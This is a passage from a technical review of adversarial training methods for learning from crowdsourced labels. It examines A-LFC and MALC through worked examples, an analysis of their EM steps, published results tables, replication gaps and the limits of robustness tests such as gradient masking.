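Joint methods look for the network and the confusion matrices that make the collected crowd labels most probable. For one item, let c(k) = ∏ⱼ πⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) be the probability of its crowd labels if the true class is k. In the three-worker example, where the two 60% workers say A and the 90% worker says B, c(A) = 0.036 and c(B) = 0.144. The true class is unknown, so the model weights these values by the network's probabilities:

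p(Yᵢ | xᵢ) = Σₖ p(k | xᵢ; θ) c(k)

Chen and colleagues compute this twice for every item, once for the natural (unaltered) input and once for an attacked copy. Let X be the natural inputs, X′ the attacked ones, and Θ the network's parameters together with all the confusion matrices. A-LFC minimises

− α log p(Y | X, Θ) − (1 − α) log p(Y | X′, Θ)

where each x′ᵢ is the input within the budget ε that makes −log p(Y | X′, Θ) as large as possible. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the attacked inputs drop out and an ordinary joint method remains, while at α = 0 the network trains on attacked inputs alone.

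The minimisation depends on the attacked inputs, which depend on the parameters. Chen and colleagues note that such problems are NP-hard in general, so A-LFC alternates between attacking the inputs and updating everything else.

### The attack on the inferred label

An attack on a training input needs a label to attack. A-LFC uses the inferred label distribution q and runs ten PGD steps within a budget of 8/255 to maximise

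− Σₖ q(tᵢ = k) log p(k | x′ᵢ; θ)

With a soft label and two classes, this attack pushes the network's probability for A further from q(A). The derivative of the loss with respect to the network's log-odds for A is p(A | x′) − q(A), so the attack lowers the probability of A if it is below q(A) and raises it if it is above.

Suppose q(A) = 0.69, so that A is the inferred class, and the network gives A a probability of 0.9. The loss is lowest when the network's probability for A equals 0.69 and rises in both directions, so an attack that starts at the natural input pushes the probability of A higher. Raising it from 0.9 to about 0.95 increases the loss as much as lowering it to 0.3 would. PGD's random starting point sometimes lands where the network gives A less than 0.69, and the attack then lowers the probability instead. A single hard label never causes this problem, because its loss always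 rises as the probability of the labelled class falls.

### The remaining updates

**The network.** Logarithms of sums are awkward to maximise, so EM uses a lower bound. For any distribution q over the classes,

log p(Yᵢ | xᵢ) ≥ Σₖ q(k) [log p(k | xᵢ; θ) + log c(k)] + H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of q. Only the first term in the brackets depends on θ. Applying the bound to both versions of the input gives the loss on which A-LFC trains the network:

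− Σᵢ Σₖ q(tᵢ = k) [α log p(k | xᵢ; θ) + (1 − α) log p(k | x′ᵢ; θ)]

The network therefore has the same soft label as its target at both inputs.

Worker j contributes Σᵢ Σₖ q(tᵢ = k) log πⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) to the bound. This term has weight α for natural inputs and 1 − α for attacked ones, and the weights sum to 1, so α cancels. Because each row of a confusion matrix must sum to 1, the derivative with respect to πⱼ(k, l) is the same for every label l in a row at the maximum. This gives the counting formula of Dawid and Skene. Attacks affect a worker's estimated skill only through q.

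**The labels.** A-LFC then combines the crowd labels with the average of the network's two predictions:

q(tᵢ = k) ∝ c(k) [α p(k | xᵢ; θ) + (1 − α) p(k | x′ᵢ; θ)]

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Set q to the majority vote and X′ to X.
2. Train the network for one pass through the data, in small batches.
3. Re-estimate every worker's confusion matrix.
4. Update q.
5. Attack all the inputs with PGD, using the new q and the new network.
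6. Return to step 2 until training converges or reaches a fixed number of passes.

Chen and colleagues trained for 200 passes. Because X′ starts out equal to X, the first pass contains no attacks. After that, A-LFC computes the attacks once per pass, whereas standard adversarial training attacks each batch just before training on it. On the music dataset, with 700 songs in batches of 64, the network is updated 11 times on one set of attacked inputs. It can learn to handle those inputs while remaining vulnerable to new attacks, though the next pass will include some of these new attacks.

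### How an attack changes the inferred label

We can apply this procedure to the three-worker item with α = 0.5. At the start, q puts all its weight on A, the majority's answer. Judged against majority votes over many items, the two 60% workers each appear to be right 76% of the time and the 90% worker 82%. If the network gives A a probability of 0.9, the first update makes q(A) about 0.95. Because this is higher than 0.9, the attack lowers the network's probability for A, say to 0.3.

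Suppose the skill estimates later settle at the correct 60% and 90% while the network's two predictions stay the same. With only the natural prediction of 0.9, as in the earlier joint method, q(A) is 0.69. A-LFC instead averages the two predictions, 0.9 and 0.3, to get 0.6. The weights become 0.036 × 0.6 = 0.0216 for A and 0.144 × 0.4 = 0.0576 for B, so q(A) is 0.27. The attack has changed the inferred class from A to B, although the photograph and the three crowd labels are the same.

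In A-LFC, the network has less influence when an attack can change its answer. If an attack turned complete confidence in A into complete confidence in B, the average would be 0.5 for each class. The network would then have no influence, and q(A) would be 0.2, as in Dawid–Skene.

This helps if the network is confident in A but the true class is B. That could easily happen here, because the network learned the majority vote in its first pass. Its 0.9 confidence in A may partly reflect the votes of the two weaker workers, and using it as independent evidence would count those votes twice. Zhu and colleagues found that a few attack steps are often enough to change a network's prediction on a mislabelled item, so a prediction that changes this easily is a reasonable warning sign.

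It does harm if the true class is A and the network has learned to recognise A from other items. A correct prediction can also be fragile, for instance when a photograph has a confusing background or lies near the class boundary. Early in training, before the network has any robustness, an attack may reverse most of its predictions. A-LFC then largely ignores the features and loses the advantage that joint methods have over Dawid–Skene.

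A more basic objection is that the attacked input is computed from the natural one, so it contains no new information about the true class. If the network's probabilities on natural inputs were accurate, 0.69 would be the right value for q(A), and averaging in the attacked prediction could only make it worse. Averaging can improve the inferred label only by correcting poor calibration. Wullschleger and colleagues found poor calibration in the crowd methods with the best F1, so this correction may often be useful, but a calibration method could make the same correction without an attack.

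The changed label also affects the workers' estimated skill. The third worker gets credit for 0.31 of a correct answer on this item when q(A) = 0.69, but 0.73 when q(A) = 0.27. If a tenth of that worker's items were like this one, their estimated accuracy would rise by about four percentage points, and they would have more influence on every other item.

The result depends on α, and in this example q favours A only when α is above 5/6. Chen and colleagues report that A-LFC performed well over many values of α, and they used 0.5 without searching for a better one. Their test of α used an attack with a budget of only 0.001, about a thirtieth of the training budget, so it is weak evidence about the best α against stronger attacks.

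### Whether A-LFC is an EM algorithm

Chen and colleagues describe steps 2 to 4 as EM, which guarantees that the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the crowd labels, never falls. Neal and Hinton (1998) show in *A View of the EM Algorithm* that both steps of EM maximise a single function, which here is the lower bound given above. The E-step chooses the q that makes the bound equal to the log-likelihood. The M-step then raises the bound or leaves it unchanged, so the log-likelihood cannot fall.

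Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) apply EM in this way to logistic regression in *Learning From Crowds* and note that the log-likelihood rises after every iteration. The following analysis of whether this guarantee carries over to A-LFC is our own.

With the attacked inputs held fixed for now, the A-LFC objective is a weighted sum of two log-likelihoods, and the bound on each is exact only under its own label distribution. In the example, the bound for the natural input is exact at q(A) = 0.69. For the attacked input, a network probability of 0.3 gives weights of 0.0108 for A and 0.1008 for B, so the bound is exact at q(A) = 0.10. A-LFC uses q(A) = 0.27 for both inputs, so neither bound is exact, and a higher bound no longer implies a higher likelihood.

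This changes what the network learns. The gradient of the stated objective would push the log-odds of A down with a strength of about 0.10 at each input, whereas A-LFC pushes them down with a strength of 0.31 at the natural input and 0.01 at the attacked one. A-LFC can also push in the wrong direction. If the attacked prediction for A were 0.2 instead of 0.3, A-LFC would set q(A) to 0.23 and pull the prediction up towards it, while the stated objective would pull it down towards 0.06. An A-LFC step that changed only this prediction would make the crowd labels less probable, so the usual guarantee does not hold.

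One could object that A-LFC is simply EM with the restriction that both inputs share one q. But the best shared q uses a weighted geometric mean of the two predictions:

q(k) ∝ c(k) p(k | x)^α p(k | x′)^(1−α)

For the example, this gives q(A) = 0.33. A-LFC's arithmetic mean would be the correct E-step for a model in which the network's prediction for an item is the average of its natural and attacked predictions. That model requires a different training loss for the network, so A-LFC's E-step and M-step come from different models.

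| Evidence taken from the network | Inferred probability of A |
|---|---|
| None (Dawid–Skene) | 0.20 |
| Natural prediction only | 0.69 |
| Attacked prediction only | 0.10 |
| Arithmetic mean (A-LFC) | 0.27 |
| Geometric mean | 0.33 |

Using the geometric mean would make the shared bound improve steadily again while the attacked inputs stay fixed, without changing any other step. However, it would also give the attack a larger effect on the inferred label. If the attack lowered the classifier's probability for A from 0.9 to 0.001, q(A) would be 0.02 with the geometric mean and 0.17 with the arithmetic mean. Experiments would be needed to determine which mean produces more robust classifiers.

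Following the stated objective exactly would probably be worse than either. The network would learn to give A a probability of 0.69 on the natural input and 0.10 on the attacked one, and so to change its answer under attack, because the objective treats the attacked copy as a separate item that may have a different true class. A-LFC avoids this by using a single q as the target for both inputs, which is arguably more important for robustness than the guarantee it loses.

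Even exact EM would guarantee that the objective improves only between attacks. Step 5 looks for inputs that worsen it, so the objective may fall at the end of every pass, as in ordinary adversarial training. In A-LFC, however, a new attack can also reverse the inferred label. Once q(A) has dropped to 0.27 while the network still gives A 0.9 on the natural input, the next attack raises the network's probability for A, perhaps to 0.98. If the network did not change in between, the two predictions would average 0.94 and q(A) would return to 0.80. In practice, the network is also moving towards its target, which may damp these swings. Anyone using A-LFC could check whether the swings persist by recording how often each item's inferred class changes from one pass to the next.

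### Why misclassified items may matter more

A-LFC gives every item the same weight, but MALC varies the weights for a reason taken from a study of adversarial training with ordinary labels. Adversarial examples are normally made from inputs that the network classifies correctly, but adversarial training also attacks training items that the network already misclassifies. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) examined how the two groups affect robustness in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*.

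They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 using ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The network classified 87% of the training images correctly. They took the misclassified 13% and an equally large set of correctly classified images, then retrained the network several times, each time changing how it handled one of the two sets. They measured robustness with 20-step PGD on the test images.

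- When they left the misclassified images unattacked during retraining, robustness dropped sharply. Leaving the correctly classified set unattacked made little difference.
- When they attacked the misclassified images with single-step FGSM instead of PGD, robustness hardly changed. The weaker attack did reduce robustness when they used it on the correctly classified set.
- When they added a penalty for changing the prediction under attack, robustness improved for both sets, but more for the misclassified one.

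They concluded that the training loss on misclassified items is more important than the strength of the attack on them. Their method, MART, builds this into the loss. Let y be the given label and h(x) the network's answer. For a misclassified item, MART counts two possible failures: the attacked input may have the wrong label, and the attack may have changed the network's answer. For a correctly classified item these are the same failure, so one term is enough. Both cases fit into one formula:

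I(h(x′) ≠ y) + I(h(x′) ≠ h(x)) · I(h(x) ≠ y)

Because such yes-or-no terms have no useful gradient, MART replaces each with a smooth one. Its loss for an item is

BCE(x′, y) + λ · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) · (1 − p(y | x))

BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty for a high probability on any single wrong class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions on the natural and attacked inputs agree and grows as they diverge. The last factor is small when the network confidently predicts the label y and close to 1 when it confidently predicts another class. Using this factor avoids a sharp division between correctly classified and misclassified items.

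Wang, Zou and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the loss in experiments on a ResNet-18. Removing the KL term, the last factor or both reduced robustness, as did replacing BCE with plain cross-entropy. The last factor helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly reduced overfitting after the 80th pass. With the full loss, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 55.57%, against 47.55% for standard adversarial training. An attack that does not use gradients did no better than PGD, which makes it less likely that the gain came from uninformative gradients.

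*The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) later disputed part of this reasoning, describing the alignment of natural and adversarial predictions as unnecessary or even harmful for misclassified items. If the natural prediction is wrong, penalizing departures from it trains the network to make the same mistake under attack.

### How MALC adapts the idea to crowd labels

MART compares the network's answer with a known label. With crowd labels that label is missing, so Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification-Aware Robust Learning from Multiple Human Labelers*, use an estimate ẑ inferred from the crowd labels. Their three-page student abstract introduces MALC, short for "Misclassification-Aware Learning from Crowds". It divides the training items into two sets:

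X⁺ = items for which the network's answer is ẑ

X⁻ = items for which it is not

The loss for each item has the same form as MART's:

L(f(x′), ẑ) + λ · μ · L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f is the network and L is cross-entropy. The first part (the label term) trains the network to predict ẑ on the attacked input. The second (the consistency term) penalises differences between the network's predictions on the natural and attacked inputs. The weight μ is the probability that the network misclassifies the item, and the constant λ balances the two terms. If μ is defined as in MART, it equals 1 − p(ẑ | x).

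Training alternates between two stages. The first stage uses PGD to attack the inputs, based on the current inferred labels. The second stage consists of an E-step and then an M-step. The E-step estimates the true labels from the attacked inputs and sorts the items into X⁺ and X⁻. The M-step updates the network and the workers' confusion matrices by backpropagating the loss above.

The abstract leaves several parts of this unclear:

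- The loss contains no confusion matrices. They can affect it only through ẑ, and choosing the most probable class has no useful gradient. The details of the update are in an appendix.
- The definitions of X⁺ and X⁻ use the natural inputs, while the description of the E-step sorts the items within the attacked set. In the three-worker example, the network answers A on the natural input and B on the attacked one, so the item would belong to different sets depending on which description is correct.
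- The abstract gives two attacks. The first stage looks for the x′ that maximises L(f(x′), ẑ), but the constraint on the loss looks for the one that maximises L(f(x), f(x′)).

MALC also replaces MART's BCE with plain cross-entropy, even though this change made MART less robust. Unlike A-LFC, which trains on the full distribution q, MALC trains on one inferred label, so an item with q(B) = 0.51 has the same target as one with q(B) = 0.99.

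### When the inferred label is wrong

On CIFAR-10, nearly all the labels are correct, so when the network disagrees with a label, the network is almost always wrong. With crowd labels, the network and ẑ may also disagree because ẑ is wrong. Suppose there are two classes, ẑ is wrong on 20% of items, and the network is right on 90% of items whether or not ẑ is right. Then the network is right and ẑ is wrong on 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of all items, while the network is wrong and ẑ is right on 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. The network would therefore have classified about 69% of the items in X⁻ correctly. If ẑ were wrong on only 10% of items, the share would still be half. A network that had already learned some of the wrong labels would disagree with them less often.

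Wang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that label noise makes the two groups hard to tell apart. They say in a footnote that they verified the difference between the groups for crowd labels, and refer to supplementary material for the evidence. The experiment by Wang, Zou and colleagues cannot show whether the difference holds for crowd labels, because their misclassified set would have contained very few wrong labels.

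MALC can count a correct prediction as misclassified when ẑ is wrong. Suppose that the true class is A but ẑ is B, and that the network again gives A a probability of 0.9 on the natural input and 0.3 on the attacked one. The weight μ is then 0.9, where it would have been 0.1 with the right label. But μ multiplies only the consistency term, which does not contain ẑ, so MALC does not put extra weight on the wrong label itself.

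At the attacked input, the label term pushes the log-odds of A down with a strength of 0.3, the network's current probability for A. The consistency term pushes them up with a strength of λ × 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 0.54λ. If λ = 1, the net push is 0.24 towards A, the correct class. The large μ gives more weight to the network's own correct answer, which partly protects the network from the wrong label.

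This protection is limited because the consistency term only requires the two predictions to agree, even if both favour B. It also pulls the natural prediction towards the attacked one, which makes the network less certain of the correct answer on the natural input. Only the label term pushes towards a particular class, so if ẑ stays wrong for long enough and the network can fit it, the loss is lowest when the network predicts B for both inputs.

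Suppose instead that the true class is B, so ẑ is right and the network is wrong. The numbers stay the same, and with λ = 1 the network still learns to give A more probability on the attacked input. This is now a mistake, and it is the harm that *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* warns about. For this item, any λ above about 0.56 causes it. Whether a large μ is useful therefore depends on whether the network or ẑ is right more often when they disagree. A network that has learned from many well-labelled items may be right more often, but a network early in training probably is not.

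The choice of attack also matters. The calculation used an attack that lowered A from 0.9 to 0.3, as an attack on consistency would. When ẑ is B, the attack on ẑ described in the first stage instead moves the input away from B and might raise A from 0.9 to 0.98. The label term then pushes the log-odds of A down with a strength of 0.98, and the consistency term adds about 0.07λ in the same direction. The protection disappears, and the wrong label has more than three times as much influence as in the earlier calculation.

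With more than two classes, an attack on ẑ pushes the input towards the other classes in proportion to their current probabilities. If the network strongly favours A, most of the push is still towards A. The two attacks in the abstract therefore conflict on confidently misclassified items, the ones MALC is meant to treat differently. In MART, Wang, Zou and colleagues saw no benefit from attacking the KL term instead of the label, but they used correct labels.

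### Aggregating first and then training adversarially

The simplest alternative is to aggregate the crowd labels, then run ordinary adversarial training on the result. Dawid–Skene can estimate each item's most probable class t̂ᵢ, which then replaces the unknown tᵢ in the min-max problem.

For the three-worker item, t̂ stays B throughout training, however the network responds to attacks. The inferred labels cannot oscillate, and the network's lack of robustness early in training cannot distort the estimates of the workers' skill. The attack always has a single class to move the input away from. The training stage can use any existing method, including MART, and can generate new attacks for each batch.

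One could also keep the uncertainty by training on q itself, which gives B a probability of 0.8. Using q for the attack as well would cause the problem with soft labels described earlier, so it may be better to train on q and use its most probable class for the attack.

The drawback, as with any two-stage method, is that aggregation ignores the features. Raykar and colleagues measured the resulting loss in performance on mammogram data, without attacks on the inputs. They simulated the labels of five radiologists of unequal skill and trained logistic-regression classifiers on them. They compared the classifiers by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen malignant region above a randomly chosen benign one. The area was 0.884 when they estimated the true labels before training the classifier, and 0.905 when they estimated the labels and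 the classifier together.

A joint method could avoid most of this loss by first inferring the labels from natural inputs alone, which gives A a probability of 0.69 in the example. The buyer would then hold those labels fixed and train a second network on them adversarially. This uses the features and still keeps attacks from changing the labels, but it requires training two networks. Any overconfidence in the first network would also carry over to the second, whereas A-LFC's averaging might have reduced it.

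It is uncertain how much accurate labels matter at the second stage. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, systematic labelling mistakes reduced clean accuracy much more than robust accuracy, so inferring better labels may mainly improve accuracy on unattacked inputs.

The published comparisons for A-LFC and MALC do not include this alternative. Chen and colleagues compared A-LFC with networks trained on majority-vote and Dawid–Skene labels, but they trained those networks without adversarial training. A-LFC also re-estimates the labels as it trains, so a higher robust accuracy could come from either difference.

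## Results on datasets labelled by crowd workers

Chen and colleagues tested A-LFC on photographs, songs and film reviews that Mechanical Turk workers had labelled, and Wang, Ma and colleagues tested MALC on the photographs and the songs. Both methods did better under attack than earlier methods for learning from crowd labels. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from handling attacks and crowd labels together.

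### The three datasets

*Learning from Multiple Annotators* (Rodrigues, Pereira and Ribeiro, 2013) collected the labels for the songs in the Music Genre Classification dataset (MGC) and the reviews in the Sentiment dataset. The LabelMe labels come from *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018).

| | LabelMe | MGC | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Photograph of an outdoor scene | 30-second song excerpt | Sentence from a film review |
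| Classes | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Training items with crowd labels | 1,000 | 700 | 5,000 |
| Test items | 1,688 | 300 | 5,428 |
| Workers | 59 | 44 | 203 |
| Crowd labels | about 2,550 | 2,946 | 27,747 |
| Labels per item | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Mean worker accuracy | 69.2% | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Standard deviation between workers | 18.1 points | 24.2 points | 17.1 points |

For the songs and reviews, Rodrigues and colleagues admitted only workers with a 95% approval rate on earlier tasks, but this did not keep out poor workers. Workers' accuracy ranged from 6.8% to 100% on the songs, where random guessing would give 10%, and from 20% to 100% on the reviews. A worker who scored 20% could have given only five labels, but one who scored 6.8% must have given at least 44, since 3 correct out of 44 is the smallest count that rounds to 6.8%.

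A few workers gave a large share of the labels. On MGC, workers gave 67 labels on average, but the number ranged from 2 to 368, so the busiest worker labelled more than half of the songs. On Sentiment, the busiest worker labelled 3,993 of the 5,000 sentences and gave a seventh of all the labels. *Improve Learning from Crowds via Generative Augmentation* (Chu and Wang, 2021) reports that about seven in eight workers on both LabelMe and MGC gave fewer than 100 labels. The mean accuracies in the table weight every worker equally, so they may differ from the share of labels that are correct.

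Any method that gives each worker a confusion matrix must estimate 100 entries per worker on MGC, which is more than the number of labels most workers gave. Rodrigues and colleagues trained one such method, the joint method of Raykar and colleagues, on both of their datasets. Its clean accuracy was 12.0% on the songs and 48.7% on the reviews, about as good as guessing. Adding a prior, which works roughly like giving each worker a few imaginary labels, raised these to 63.0% and 70.8%. A model with one reliability number per worker reached 64.0% and 72.4%, and training on majority votes gave 59.0% and 70.3%.

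A-LFC re-estimates the matrices with the plain counting formula, and Chen and colleagues do not mention a prior. A-LFC's scores on the songs are far above chance, so it did not collapse in the same way, but there is still little evidence about most workers.

Majority voting gives the correct label for 76.9% of the LabelMe training images. All three workers who labelled one LabelMe photograph of a street called it "inside city". The model in *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds*, which uses both the image and each worker's habits, still inferred "street". It got another photograph wrong, apparently because the workers involved had supplied too few labels for the model to estimate how they tended to err.

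### The 2022 trials of A-LFC

Chen and colleagues used small networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units. For LabelMe, they put this layer on top of the convolutional layers of VGG, a network already trained on other images. The song network takes 124 acoustic measurements as input, so an attacker alters those measurements and not the recording. The perturbation budget in training was 8/255, or about 0.031. Chen and colleagues ran every experiment 50 times and report the averages, mostly as curves.

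Chen and colleagues began with networks that had no adversarial training. One learned from the true labels, two from labels aggregated by majority voting or Dawid–Skene, and two directly from the crowd labels, through AggNet and the Crowd Layer. In most cases, the networks that relied on crowd labels had much lower accuracy under FGSM attacks than the one trained on true labels. They conclude that noise in crowd labels makes a classifier more vulnerable.

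Part of this difference exists before any attack. When Rodrigues and Pereira trained a similar network on LabelMe, its clean accuracy was 90.0% with true labels and 76.7% with majority votes. An attack that overturned half of each network's correct answers would reduce these accuracies to 45% and about 38%. The network trained on votes would score lower even though its correct answers were no easier to overturn. The share of correct answers that an attack overturns would be a better measure of the extra vulnerability, at least where clean accuracies differ this much.

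In the white-box tests, A-LFC scored highest against all four attacks on all three datasets. Its average robust accuracy was 10.05% higher than that of the Crowd Layer, which Chen and colleagues treat as the state of the art. The lead grew with the attack budget, so the average depends on which budgets are included. The curves cover budgets up to about 0.03 for LabelMe and MGC but only about 0.01 for Sentiment.

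A-LFC's average lead was 11.34% in the black-box tests, which used adversarial examples made on a substitute network. All the methods did better than in the white-box tests. In some cases the Crowd Layer scored slightly higher than A-LFC at budgets below 0.02. Chen and colleagues explain that such small changes have little effect on any of the networks, which would account for a tie but not for A-LFC falling behind. A likelier reason is that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean data, an effect Sanyal and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. A budget of 0.02 is nearly two thirds of the training budget, so someone who expects only weak transfer attacks might gain little from A-LFC.

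The test of α, the weight on natural inputs, used an attack budget of only 0.001, which was too small to reveal much of the benefit of training against attacks with a budget of 8/255. With a larger budget, the test could have measured what the attacked inputs contribute, because A-LFC trains on natural inputs alone at α = 1.

### How well A-LFC estimated the workers' skill

Chen and colleagues compared A-LFC's confusion matrices with the true ones for the six workers who gave the most labels on each dataset. They report the numbers for Sentiment, where the two classes are −1 and +1. The entries below are each worker's probability of labelling correctly.

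| Worker | Class −1, true | Class −1, estimated | Class +1, true | Class +1, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.647 | 0.622 | 0.839 | 0.878 |
| 2 | 0.491 | 0.505 | 0.482 | 0.496 |
| 3 | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.921 | 0.964 |
| 4 | 0.930 | 0.879 | 0.875 | 0.925 |
| 5 | 0.674 | 0.636 | 0.843 | 0.873 |
| 6 | 0.452 | 0.470 | 0.823 | 0.896 |

The estimates are off by about 0.04 on average. Worker 2 was one of the six busiest workers but was right only about half the time, no better than chance. A-LFC's two estimates for this worker are both so close to 0.5 that the worker's labels have almost no effect on the inferred ones.

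A-LFC overestimated how well all six workers did on class +1 and underestimated how well four of them did on class −1. This could happen if it wrongly inferred −1 for some +1 sentences that had confused the workers. Removing those sentences from class +1 would make the workers look better on that class, and adding them to class −1 would make the good workers look worse there.

These workers' matrices are also the easiest to estimate, because there are only two classes and each worker gave so many labels. The comparison leaves out the many workers who gave few labels, for whom the estimates are likely to be worst. Chen and colleagues also do not show the matrices that Dawid–Skene or AggNet would have produced, so it is unclear whether training on attacked inputs made the estimates better or worse.

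### MALC's scores on the music dataset

Wang, Ma and colleagues give one table of results, which covers white-box attacks on MGC. VW, VW-B and MW are versions of the Crowd Layer. All scores are robust accuracies in percent.

| Attack | Majority voting | AggNet | Crowd Layer (VW) | Crowd Layer (VW-B) | Crowd Layer (MW) | A-LFC | MALC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 43.33 | 40.80 | 46.40 | 46.47 | 32.47 | 54.13 | 57.27 |
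| PGD | 38.00 | 40.87 | 45.20 | 44.80 | 31.53 | 53.60 | 57.00 |
| CW | 1.93 | 1.73 | 11.20 | 12.80 | 13.80 | 19.83 | 21.33 |
| MIM | 40.00 | 42.93 | 45.87 | 45.40 | 31.80 | 53.53 | 57.13 |
| Average | 30.82 | 31.58 | 37.17 | 37.37 | 27.40 | 45.27 | 48.18 |

MALC had the highest score against every attack. Wang, Ma and colleagues report that it is 6.43% more robust than A-LFC on average. This is a relative gain. The average scores were 48.18% for MALC and 45.27% for A-LFC, a difference of 2.91 percentage points. Against CW, the most damaging attack, the difference was 1.50 points.

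A difference of 2.91 points is about nine of the 300 test songs. The choice of songs alone gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 2.9 points. MALC and A-LFC were tested on the same songs, so a song-by-song comparison would be more precise, but it would require the individual results. The lead is consistent across the four attacks, but this adds less evidence than it seems to because all four use the same songs.

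Each score for an individual attack may also rest on only five training runs, compared with 50 in the 2022 trials. We infer this from the rounding, because 27 of the 28 scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 1,500, which is what five runs on 300 songs would give.

Wang, Ma and colleagues report the LabelMe scores, black-box scores and experimental settings in an appendix. The table does not include the attack budget, so its scores are hard to compare with the 2022 curves.

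### Relative or absolute gains

Chen and colleagues do not make clear whether their gains of 10.05% and 11.34% are relative or in percentage points. If the Crowd Layer's average robust accuracy were 40%, a relative gain of 10.05% would put A-LFC at 44.0%, while a gain of 10.05 points would put it at 50.05%.

There is some evidence that the 10.05% is a relative gain and some that it is a gain in percentage points. The MALC abstract uses nearly the same phrase, "higher test robustness", for a gain that is certainly relative, and Pengpeng Chen, Yongqiang Yang and Zhijun Chen co-wrote both papers. However, A-LFC leads the Crowd Layer in MALC's table by between 7.90 and 17.87 points, depending on the version, or by between 21% and 65% in relative terms. A figure of 10.05 is within the range in points and well below the relative range. But the 2022 average covers three datasets and probably includes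 small budgets at which the methods barely differ, so a relative gain of 10.05% remains possible.

### Which version of the Crowd Layer?

The size of A-LFC's lead also depends on which version of Crowd Layer (CL) it is compared with. Chen and colleagues write that they implemented "the MV version of CL", but the versions Rodrigues and Pereira define are VW (weights), VB or VW+B (biases) and MW (a full matrix). "MV" may be a misprint for MW, or it could mean that Chen and colleagues initialised the layer with majority votes, as they did for their worker parameters in general.

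In MALC's table, the VW-B version averages 37.37% and the MW version 27.40%. If the 2022 trials used MW and it did equally badly there, a large part of A-LFC's lead could come from comparing it with a weak version of the competitor. With VW-B, the lead on MGC shrinks from 17.87 points to 7.90.

It is unclear why MW does so badly. It has 4,400 worker parameters on MGC, against 440 for VW, and only 2,946 labels to learn them from, so overfitting is a plausible cause. But the ratio is nearly the same on LabelMe, with 3,776 parameters for about 2,550 labels, and Rodrigues and Pereira found MW the most accurate version there on unaltered images, with 83.2% against 81.1% for VW. MW also has the highest score of the three against CW in MALC's table. Clean accuracies on MGC would show whether MW learned the genres poorly or was easier to attack.

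### How much adversarial training contributes by itself

Neither paper lists a competitor that combines aggregation with adversarial training, so A-LFC's lead over the Crowd Layer could come from attacking the training inputs or from its treatment of the workers. To separate these effects, one would need four scores, and MALC's table has three of them:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
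|---|---|---|
| Majority voting first | 30.82 | not reported |
| Labels and network learned together | 31.58 (AggNet) | 45.27 (A-LFC) |

AggNet is close to A-LFC without the attacked inputs. Replacing majority voting with AggNet adds 0.76 points, and replacing AggNet with A-LFC adds another 13.69. If the two effects were additive, adversarial training on majority votes would score about 44.5%, and the joint treatment of workers would account for less than one point of A-LFC's average.

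The effects may well not be additive. A wrong label points the training attack in the wrong direction, so better labels could help adversarial training more than ordinary training. Unlike AggNet, A-LFC also lets attacks influence the inferred labels, which could help or hurt. Without adversarial training, the VW versions of Crowd Layer beat majority voting by more than six points. This suggests that how a method models workers can affect robust accuracy, even though AggNet's approach made little difference. In the worst case for A-LFC, adversarial training on majority votes or Dawid–Skene labels would do just as well.

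MALC is usefully compared with A-LFC, which does use adversarial training. But MALC differs from A-LFC in the loss, the attack and the form of the inferred label. To show that the weighting of misclassified items causes the gain, Wang, Ma and colleagues would have to remove only that weighting. Another useful comparison would be with MART trained on Dawid–Skene labels, since it has the same weighting but fixes the labels beforehand.

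### Replication

No independent team appears to have replicated either set of results. In their survey, Ibrahim and colleagues mention attacks that add designed noise to an item's features, alongside a longer discussion of dishonest workers, but they do not test the claim. MALC is also very recent. It was presented on 23 January 2026, according to Underline (2026), a site that hosts recordings of conference talks.

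Independent tests matter because each team ran the competing methods itself. *crowd-hpo* (2025), a study of how to choose training settings for crowd methods, notes that most work in the field presents a new method alongside its competitors. It examines whether the rule for choosing settings changes how the methods rank. With 700 training songs and ten classes, a different learning rate or stopping point could plausibly change a score by as much as MALC's lead.

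Chen and colleagues give a GitHub address for their code. A copy on the Chinese platform GitLink, *A-LFC* by yangyongqiang, lists only a README file from a single initial commit, so it can't be used to repeat the trials. The missing comparison would still be easy to run, because Rodrigues and colleagues have published the labels for the songs and reviews, the networks have one hidden layer, and adversarial training on aggregated labels needs no new method.

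## How far the robustness tests can be trusted

A robust accuracy of 53.60% means that one particular attack failed on 53.60% of the test items. A better attack might succeed on many of those items, so anyone who reruns the trials of A-LFC and MALC should also test the classifiers against stronger attacks.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

A classifier h is robust on a test item x with true label t if it answers t at every input within the budget. An attack tries a few of these inputs and settles on one, x′. Therefore

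P(h answers t everywhere within ε of x) ≤ P(h(x′) = t)

where the left side is the true robust accuracy and the right side is the measured one. A successful attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable at x, but a failed attack does not prove that it is safe there.

A test can greatly overstate robustness when gradients do not lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist, a problem known as gradient masking. Suppose a network's score for the true class is 110 above all the others. The softmax then gives every other class a probability of at most e^−110, or about 10^−48, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, so FGSM does not move the input and PGD stays at its random starting point. Multiplying an undefended network's scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing its answers or making it more robust.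 Defensive distillation appeared robust for much the same reason, until the CW attack broke it by using the scores before the softmax.

Rounding the inputs or adding randomness to the network can also make gradients useless. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of these completely and one partly.

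### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

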